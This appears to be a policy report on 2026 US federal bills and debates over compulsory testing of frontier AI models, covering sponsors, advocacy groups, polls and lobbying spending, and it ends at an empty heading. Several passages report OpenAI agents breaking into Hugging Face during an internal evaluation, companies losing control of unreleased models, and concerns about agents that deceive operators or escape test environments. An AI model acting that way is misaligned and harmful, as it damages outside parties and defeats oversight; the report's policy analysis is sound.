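According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, these orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's text applies this limit to the president too. If catastrophic risk was a substantial part of its reason, the administration could no longer use other laws instead, as it did with export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. It could still say it was acting for another reason, such as Chinese access to the model.

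### No federal testing and no CAISI

The bill's 74 pages do not mention CAISI or NIST, and they do not require anyone to give the government a model before release. Under the June draft, CAISI would have licensed the IVOs, but the FRONTIER Act gives that job to the Under Secretary. The most likely explanation is that the draft was split, since CAISI had received its own bill, H.R. 9363, a month earlier.

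Two provisions come close to federal testing. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a top-tier developer at any time, for example to check earlier findings, but an IVO would carry it out. If the Secretary has published methods for judging imminent catastrophic risk, the department must also apply them to the model before the Secretary makes the finding required for a final order. CAISI's staff would be obvious candidates for that work. But the bill gives the department access only to the IVO's reports and supporting materials, so officials would need the developer's consent, or some other power, to test the model themselves.

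A company that finds its new model is very good at breaking into software could decide not to show it to CAISI and still comply fully with the FRONTIER Act. If the company were among the five or so largest, an IVO would probably learn of the problem and tell the government. If it were smaller, Commerce might learn only what the company chose to put in its release-day report.

The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day Obernolte introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no further action by early September. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the first cosponsors, pushed for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, he also wanted to add rules on containing models, according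 to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). No markup seems to have followed. Support grew to 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### Trahan's revision

In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers that begin on 3 January 2027, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. She published a section-by-section outline on 19 November but had not released the bill text by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

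According to Politico, as cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would require developers to report more kinds of safety incident. It would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The additions make sense for a law that would take two years to come into full effect, because a company that automates its own research may have its most dangerous models internally long before it sells any. None of the reported changes would introduce federal testing.

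Obernolte has not signed on, and Politico reported that Trahan may go ahead without him, in which case the bill would lose the Republican who introduced it. The outline had been out for less than two weeks when he was described as having "not yet" signed on, so the two may still be negotiating.

Trahan also has competition from three other House members. On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline for their own broad AI safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

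### Compulsory federal review before release

Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the American AI Security Act would make government review of AI models compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers of covered foundation models would have to give the NSA access to each model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about the model's training, their own safety tests and their deployment plans. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the Pentagon and the NSA.

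The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and could recommend changes. The developer could generally release the model only after making those changes.

Much of this resembles Executive Order 14409, except that testing would be compulsory. The NSA already has the leading technical role under the order, and the 30 days match the longest period for which a developer may volunteer a model. But the order covers only cyber capabilities. Under the bill, a company that submitted a model on 1 January for a planned March release might have to wait until 2 March for an answer.

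If the government doesn't finish the review in time, the developer may release the model anyway. This exception protects companies from months of agency delay. But if the NSA had too few qualified people, the exception would also let developers release models without a completed review, and checks would be weakest in the weeks with the most releases. The review requirement would achieve little unless Congress paid for enough testers.

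Gottheimer argues that private testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He has a point about clearances, because an IVO under the FRONTIER Act could hire former weapons scientists but would still need the government's cooperation to run classified tests. The bill has made minimal progress, with two sponsors and a referral to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

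Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a Senate bill with a similar aim, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an evaluation program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, when asked, provide whatever the department needed, including the code, training data and weights. A developer that didn't comply could not legally deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, sets only maximum fines, so a court could impose one that a rich company would hardly notice.

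The Energy Department makes some sense as the choice because its nuclear weapons laboratories have large computers, staff with clearances and long experience of keeping secrets. They would need all three to test a frontier model and protect its weights from theft. CAISI, with $10 million a year, could not build similar capacity soon.

Under the bill, a developer would have to take part in the program to deploy a model, but the model would not have to pass the tests. The department would test the model, simulate attempts to get around its safeguards and report the results to the company, which could then release it. Within about a year, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and Congress could decide whether bad results should have consequences. Waiting to decide has some merit, because nobody yet knows what a sensible pass mark would be. But if the first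 tests found something alarming, the government would have to rely on other laws to stop the release. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill doesn't appear to have had a committee vote. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### The talks between Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune

The Senate negotiations of September 2026 had more powerful people behind them. Ted Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, John Thune, as majority leader, controls what reaches the floor, and Amy Klobuchar was the senior Democrat in the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays the terms from a Reuters report, whose sources were two Senate aides, a lobbyist in the talks and another person who knew about them. The senators had not published any text.

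According to the aides, the draft would put a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A duty of care is a general standard of conduct, familiar from negligence cases, so completing a list of required tests might not be enough to meet it. A developer might have to show after harm occurred that it had acted as a careful company would have, which may well include testing for the danger that came about. How much this would change depends on who could enforce the duty and in which court. The published accounts don't include either detail.

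The bill would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how far this power would go. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough for the bill to apply.

The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Roll Call reported that Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges", which sounds more like the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers. A bill could include both, with officials testing for weapons risks and private firms testing for the rest. But whoever runs the tests also supplies the evidence for blocking a model, so the choice of tester affects how often the government would block one.

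Cruz had already canceled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety bills. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to both Cruz and Klobuchar in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that a markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. That explanation doesn't identify the issue that stalled the talks. It was most likely testing, the main disagreement two weeks earlier. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, and the parties tend to split on that too. The approaching election probably made agreement harder, since a party that expects to gain seats has a reason to wait.

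### Cantwell, Warner and Lieu

Cantwell took no part in those talks. Her October framework consists of six points and has no legislative text, but it matters more than such an outline normally would because she is now in line to return as chair of the Commerce Committee in January.

Under her proposal for "continuous" testing, NIST would write federal safety standards for frontier models, including open-source ones. The standards would include ways to deal with loss of control and with AI agents that escape from secure testing environments. The government and outside groups would then test the models, and independent auditors would confirm that developers complied with the standards. Systems with dangerous capabilities, or the ability to improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls, would get closer review.

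The standards would fill a gap in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. If NIST specified what a safe model must do, officials and courts could act on test results. But NIST would have to write standards for a technology that testers are still learning how to measure, and then keep them up to date. The framework doesn't specify whether a model must meet the standards before release or only at some later point.

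An aide to the committee's Democrats told Roll Call that testers with national security expertise might handle questions about biological and nuclear weapons, while outside firms might check whether AI agents deceive their operators or try to escape. This division is close to the compromise that Cruz and Klobuchar could have reached. The aide said the framework could become more than one bill and that Cantwell wanted Republican partners.

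Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who may become chair of the Intelligence Committee, published a plan in July that includes a SAFE AI Act. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the act would have NIST lead a process to test and verify AI models, and would ban software meant to bypass AI safety controls. The process could be compulsory, or it could be a more orderly version of the voluntary testing CAISI does now. In either case, the ban would need careful drafting because legitimate testers use the same tools as attackers.

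In the House, Ted Lieu of California is drafting what he calls "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill", according to Broadband Breakfast. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November, so he will help set the agenda of the new majority. He has not published a text, and his description could fit either a bill that relies on private verifiers or one that sends every model to CAISI.

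### Shutdown powers and bans

Another Lieu bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), is further along but has little to do with testing. He and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Companies would have to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. They would also have to report certain serious incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after such an incident. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year. Penalties run to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants it passed in the lame-duck session.

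The bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have covered that breach. It applies only to incidents outside red-teaming and other structured testing, and only to systems a company offers to others. The breach began during an internal evaluation of a model OpenAI had not released. The bill's shutdown power would also work only after something had gone wrong, and officials would have no new way to find out beforehand which models were dangerous.

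The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, goes much further and would ban superintelligence outright. Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that it would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold, until a federal safety and review process is running. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The pause could not end without some form of federal model review, but the bill would not write the present testing into law, and it would stop the companies from building the models that CAISI tests.

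The table compares these proposals, and the two bills that keep testing voluntary, with the five forms a law could take. Only the Gottheimer-Lawler and Hawley-Blumenthal bills have text that would require developers to submit to federal tests.

| Proposal | Form it would take | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Establishes CAISI; protects what volunteers share | Introduced in the Senate |
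| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Establishes CAISI; protects what volunteers share | Approved by the House Science Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Private audits; power to restrict a model | Before two House committees |
| Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | Private audits, with added ones for self-improving AI | Outline |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer-Lawler) | Compulsory federal testing; power to hold back a release | Before two House committees |
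| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley-Blumenthal) | Compulsory federal testing | Introduced in the Senate |
| Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune draft | Power to block a release; testers in dispute | Talks stalled, no public text |
| Cantwell's framework | Compulsory federal testing; private audits | Principles |
| Warner's SAFE AI Act | Federal testing, perhaps compulsory | Proposal in a policy framework |
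| Lieu's testing, auditing and disclosure bill | Testing and audits, testers not yet known | In drafting |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Power to restrict a model after an incident | Before a House committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outright ban, and a pause until federal review exists | Introduced in both chambers |

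## Who supports and who opposes a testing law, and their reasons

People who work on frontier AI policy rarely ask the government to stop testing models, but they disagree about whether developers should have to take part, who should run the tests, and whether a bad result should be able to stop a release. So two groups that both support testing may want opposite things from the same bill.

Two proposals from the first week of December differ on who would test the models. Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy turned their November outline into a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. (Senator Warner's proposal has the same name but is separate.) Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, put out the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model.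 Both the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave the evaluations to private verifiers (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three proposals would let the government block a dangerous model, but only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

### Developers

OpenAI's position has changed a lot in little more than a year. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) urged California to include agreements with CAISI in any route for complying with state AI rules, which would have made voluntary federal testing a partial substitute for a state mandate. In its 2026 blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI proposed making CAISI the government's primary institution for frontier AI safety. On 9 September 2026, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Lehane asked for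 common testing requirements, independent assessments and clear rules on reporting incidents, and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned.

Six days later Lehane endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act at a roundtable with lawmakers. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI had never before supported a federal mandate for outside assessments. The endorsement was only partial, and a company can sincerely want mandatory private audits but still fight a bill that sends its models to the NSA. But Lehane also wrote that governments should set shared standards for when development must slow or stop, which goes further than most companies do.

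Anthropic asked for compulsory testing three months earlier. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that within four years models had gone from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Legislation moves far more slowly, so he wanted Congress to start work on it. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Executive Order 14409 covers only cybersecurity, and only for companies that volunteer.

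Anthropic's CEO went further on 30 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He proposed risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, independent tests with a government power to block unsafe models, and outside evaluators with "employee-like access". He also suggested that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still rejected a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable".

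Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, agreed with much of this but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for it. He said the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have displaced some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock understood Anthropic to be saying that the draft was a mistake, and he didn't believe it. Amodei has promised to make a strong law one of his top priorities as chief executive. The SAFE AI Act contains much of what Amodei asked for, so Anthropic could soon show that Bullock was wrong by lobbying for it.

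The other large companies have committed to less. Google, Microsoft and xAI have also made proposals, but Common Dreams describes Amodei's as more detailed and more explicit about limits. In September the heads of Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined Altman and Amodei in signing a voluntary accord with Trump that relies on internal and external auditors, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press story. Signing doesn't mean a company opposes a law, since OpenAI and Anthropic signed while asking for one. But a company that would prefer to avoid a law could point to the accord instead.

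### Safety and consumer groups

On 16 September, 20 organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders to demand, at a minimum, binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. The signatories of the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), included safety groups such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, consumer groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They didn't specify whether federal staff or private firms should examine the models, which probably made it easier for all 20 to sign.

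Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft of the FRONTIER Act because it would have displaced too many state laws. The group changed its position after the sponsors narrowed that provision. Nicholas Garcia, its senior policy counsel, called the bill the best proposal so far in an analysis that Trahan circulated, and wrote that the frontier needs "real rules, not voluntary guardrails" (Lori Trahan's office's *ICYMI*).

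The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which wants audits for every frontier developer, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date. It asked for clearer auditing provisions and wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, found the bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft but said important issues remained. Both comments come from *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise compiled by the office of Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill, though the reservations make the praise more believable.

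ARI was more critical of the bill. Its president, Brad Carson, said in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that a market of private verifiers would take years to set up, and that meanwhile a developer could weigh the costs and benefits itself and decide that a high-risk model was safe enough to release. ARI also wanted a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Public Knowledge and Encode, which had praised the bill, still signed ARI's September letter demanding binding federal safety standards of a kind the bill does not set. The two positions may be compatible, since a group can ask for what it wants and still support the best bill it thinks might pass.

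The Alliance for Secure AI also signed. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, managed Republican Senator John Cornyn's 2014 campaign but talks about the industry much as progressives do. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin), he linked public anger to fear of losing jobs and to the corruption of "Big Tech oligarchs".

Some groups also wanted a statute because the White House had kept its voluntary testing framework secret. A statute would be public, even if the tests carried out under it stayed classified. In September, more than two dozen advocates from the left and the right, led by ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and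 beyond*.

### Republicans and the right-of-center institutes

The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center technology institute, favors the FRONTIER Act for nearly the same reason that ARI distrusts it. Its chief economist, Samuel Hammond, praised the bill as "light-touch", and Daniel King, a research fellow there, argued that Congress shouldn't write today's technical standards into law. He thinks licensed private verifiers competing for clients would update their methods faster than Congress could, and would attract engineers from the AI companies and veterans of the insurance industry.

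King also wants Congress to "invest heavily" in CAISI. He wants its staff to develop measurement methods that government and industry can share, and other officials to handle licensing and enforcement. His institute can therefore support a permanent, well-funded CAISI that doesn't decide which models reach the market. OpenAI's blueprint gives CAISI a larger role. The SAFE AI Act would go much further and let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve.

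Republicans in Congress disagree with each other more than the institutes do. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate" and that the country would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is retiring, wanted the industry to work out its own rules and the penalties for breaking them. Congress could then "codify some of them", he said in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

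Hawley's bill with Blumenthal would replace voluntary testing with compulsory testing, but he describes the change modestly. He told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally, and that he wanted to "firm it up so we know that it's going to be done going forward". That description may help him with colleagues who dislike mandates. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee also favors a federal role in testing, but she has cosponsored a bill that would make CAISI permanent and let developers refuse testing.

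In the House, Maloy supports the SAFE AI Act and Lawler supports the compulsory NSA review. Some conservatives object to provisions other than testing. Chip Roy of Texas attacked the June draft because it would override state laws, which he called a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Dropping that provision might win over a few such members but lose others who saw it as the bill's main purpose.

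### Democrats who think testing is too weak

Democrats broadly agree that voluntary testing isn't enough, but they disagree about what should replace it. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), even though Trahan had helped write it. By September, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries was citing her work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI.

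Trahan and Gottheimer disagree about which agency should test the models. Trahan wants oversight in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", rather than in the national security agencies, but an open process can't use secret questions. Gottheimer wants the NSA because its staff have the clearances to judge weapons risks, but voters can't easily check what the NSA finds. CAISI, which is part of Commerce, already tries to combine the two approaches by running classified tests, which suggests that a compromise is possible.

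Sanders and Casar, the sponsors of the superintelligence ban, consider all of this inadequate. On the day Amodei's November essay appeared, Casar wrote, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna of California, a cosponsor, plans a separate bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. Abdul El-Sayed, who has just won a Senate seat in Michigan, would ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement and create an independent safety agency. A new group called Irreplaceable has started a campaign to halt all frontier development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

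Their most serious objection is that testing may reassure people without making them safer. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argued that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell what dangers a model will pose later. Companies might then carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". If so, a testing law could be worse than none, because it would remove the pressure for a stronger one. But Daniel Kokotajlo, of the same organization, signed ARI's letter calling for compulsory audits. Supporters of a pause can reasonably see testing as a first step, particularly since Sanders and Casar's pause would end only once a federal review process exists.

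### The main arguments and the replies to them

The companies that want a law often argue for equal treatment. Under voluntary testing, a careful developer can lose customers to a competitor that skips it. Anthropic made a similar point about SB 53, a California law on AI transparency. In a statement quoted in CX Today's *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy*, it warned that without such a law, companies might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". A legal duty would make every covered company wait for testing. It would also remain in force if a Commerce Secretary lost interest, although Congress could still deny the testing office funding.

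Johnson replies that companies that want to slow down should do so. This doesn't solve the problem, because a company that slows down alone loses customers. His argument about China is stronger, since no American law can make a Chinese laboratory wait, but its strength depends on the length of the delay. Johnson was arguing against a moratorium, and a 30-day review would reduce an American developer's lead by far less.

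Mandatory testing might make developers less candid with the government. Developers now frequently send CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, and their engineers can discuss a weakness without worrying that the answer will delay a product. If a bad result could block a release, a company would have a reason to send only what the statute required and have its lawyers review every email. Every American developer CAISI has worked with volunteered, so nobody knows how much candor would decline under a mandate.

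The organizations behind ARI's letter argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which the companies lost control of unreleased models. A developer is likely to be most guarded about its worst results, which are the ones the government most needs. H.R. 9363 is meant to protect candor by keeping the tests voluntary and forbidding regulators to use what companies share. The embedded evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would rely less on what a company chooses to send, though they would still need its engineers to explain what they were looking at.

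Another worry is that Congress will write tests into law that are obsolete by the time anyone runs them. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verifiers, warned against writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place". That is a good reason not to put a particular test in a statute, but hardly any of the bills would do so. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Energy Department design the tests, and Gottheimer and Lawler's would leave the detailed rules to the Commerce Department.

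The thresholds are more open to criticism, and private verification doesn't solve that. King, who otherwise admires the FRONTIER Act, objects that officials could never lower its computing threshold. He suggests that a model should also qualify if it scores high enough on benchmarks the Commerce Department chooses.

The science of testing may be further behind than either side admits. In a markup of OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods that don't yet exist. An auditor can check whether a company filed a report on time, but it is much harder to work out whether a model that behaved well in testing will behave well with a million users. Supporters can reply that testers will develop better methods only by testing models,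 and that a law could begin by requiring access to models and add pass marks later. Hawley and Blumenthal take roughly this approach.

People also disagree about who should do the testing. Gottheimer doubts that outside firms could replace the government, while King thinks the private market would attract more talent than the government can. ARI thinks that market would be slow to appear. Federal testing could also be slow to start, since most measures in the SAFE AI Act, which relies on federal evaluators, would take 18 months to come into force. Government and private testers would both draw on the same small group of people who understand these models, most of whom already work for the developers.

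Smaller companies have reason to be wary when market leaders request regulation, because a developer that already has a safety team and a published framework can comply more cheaply than one that has to build both. The usual remedy is to exempt smaller companies. Lehane wants rules only for "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill would spare startups "unnecessary federal red tape" (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

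These thresholds protect a startup that makes software for dentists, but they do much less for a well-funded company trying to catch up with OpenAI, because that company would take on the full costs just as it became a serious competitor. Still, Bullock's complaint about the October draft points to what may be the larger danger, which is that a big company gains more from a weak law that keeps stronger rules away than from a strict law that slightly inconveniences its rivals.

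Open-weight models are hard to fit into any of these schemes. Lehane doesn't want frontier rules to become "open-weights policy by another name", and he notes that most open models are not at the frontier and compete on cost, speed and control. A capability threshold would exempt those models. But he also expects open models from around the world to approach today's frontier, and nobody can recall them after release.

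A testing law would be harder to apply to foreign models. Congress can require an American company to submit its model, but a laboratory in Hangzhou can publish its weights without U.S. approval. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, according to MeriTalk, but a hospital or a criminal could still download them. Opponents can fairly argue that a testing law would bind the companies most willing to cooperate. Supporters can answer that those companies still make the most capable models, so testing them would give officials time to prepare for new dangers before they appear in open models.

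### How the Hugging Face breach and Jacob Coxon's resignation moved Congress

Two events in the summer and early autumn of 2026 made it harder to argue that the companies had the risks under control. The first was the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed in July, two days before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. The breach gave the sponsors a concrete example to cite, though it didn't lead to the bill, since they had already spent seven weeks revising their June draft. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said an incident like this "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire".

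In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. His resignation probably gave Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune a reason to return to work they had already started. Aides told Roll Call that their bill built on one Thune and Klobuchar had taken through committee in the previous Congress. LaCasse reports that people familiar with the three senators' talks told Semafor the resignation was the main motive for the bill, but that probably overstates its role.

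The same week, Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about the breach and announced plans for a subcommittee investigation. On 15 September he and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that recent attacks by swarms of agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". By then several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had gone public with similar fears. Such warnings are harder for outsiders to dismiss when they come from several people at competing companies than from one researcher.

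Republican leaders were less receptive. Johnson called the warnings overstated, and the House prepared to leave for six weeks without acting. Several senators told Roll Call that their party's policy lunch on 15 September hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth. John Barrasso, the Republican whip, thought no proposal was ready for a vote. Solender notes that crises have most often prompted large bipartisan laws in recent years, such as the infrastructure and gun safety acts after the pandemic and the Capitol attack. This shock came two months before an election, and neither party had settled on a bill.

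The breach also changed what some legislators wanted a law to cover. The model was still unreleased, so a government test just before the public launch would have come too late. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use and Amodei's proposed risk assessment before training are better suited to this kind of accident.

### What the public thinks

Polls show that Americans are uneasy about AI, but the results are less informative about their views on testing. WPXI reports that in a September 2026 survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast". People who gave that answer might want federal tests, a complete halt or better protection for their jobs.

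The most quoted number comes from an NBC News exit poll in November, in which 56% of voters called the issue a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin, who report that 23% said "crucial" and 33% said "major", describe the issue as data centers, the large buildings that house AI computers and use a lot of electricity. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* and Crowell & Moring both describe it as "AI and data centers". Under either wording, voters could say "crucial" because their electricity bills had doubled, without having considered whether a model can help build a weapon.

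The format also lets a voter call many issues major without ranking them. Voters' top concerns were the economy, high fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. A Marquette poll before the election also found strong opposition to data centers among Wisconsin voters, but they were less concerned about data centers than about the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

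Researchers surveyed 1,000 American adults in August and described the results in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. They found that 65% opposed building data centers in their own communities, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. Asked to explain their views in their own words, respondents mentioned environmental damage most often (28%), followed by quality of life (15%). Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry.

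Voters don't entirely separate data centers from AI, however. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, a CBS News exit poll of thousands of voters, found that most thought AI would do more harm than good, and that those voters opposed having a data center nearby. Most self-identified Republicans also opposed one, even as they voted for Republican candidates. Republicans in Congress therefore have some reason to look tough on the industry, whatever their leaders prefer. But they could address much of this anger by restricting data centers, without voting on government testing of AI models.

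## Lobbying and campaign spending by the AI industry

Companies can influence a testing bill in several ways. They employ lobbyists, who register with Congress and report every quarter what their clients spent and which subjects they raised. They pay dues to trade associations, which lobby for a whole industry. Executives, investors and sometimes the companies themselves give to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Companies also advise officials and congressional staff on what a bill should contain. Much of this advice is private, so outsiders know less about it than about the other methods.

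### Spending on federal lobbying

Older technology companies still spend the most. Most of the figures below come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), both by Issue One, a nonprofit that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics. Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group, republished Issue One's first-quarter numbers. Anthropic's total for 2025 comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

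| Company | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $13.1 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | $9.4 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | $5.6 million |
| Nvidia | $5.0 million | $2.6 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $2.2 million |

Axios puts Google's lobbying spending for the second quarter of 2026 at $3.57 million, while Issue One puts Alphabet's at $5.3 million. Issue One's figure is higher, probably because it includes Google's sister companies.

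Nvidia ($2.15 million), Anthropic ($2.11 million) and OpenAI ($1.53 million) each spent a company record on lobbying in the third quarter, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia reports under a different legal definition of lobbying, so its figure isn't strictly comparable with the other two. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, first spent more than $1 million in a quarter in summer 2025, according to an Axios count reported by TheFly.

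Meta spent more than two and a half times CAISI's annual funding on lobbying in 2025, but very little of that money may have gone to lobbying on frontier testing. Companies report a total for all their lobbying and don't have to divide it by subject. In the spring of 2026, Meta's lobbyists worked on children's safety, privacy and energy as well as AI.

Some companies do list testing in their lobbying filings. In the third quarter, OpenAI reported lobbying on cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts federal rules on releasing new models among the industry's main concerns. But Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing a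 subject in a filing doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed a given provision. Anthropic, which has asked for mandatory tests, could file the same report as a company trying to block them.

Trade associations spend less. TechNet reported $440,000 for the second quarter and NetChoice reported $60,000. They are still useful to a company because they can oppose a popular bill in its place.

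### The super PACs

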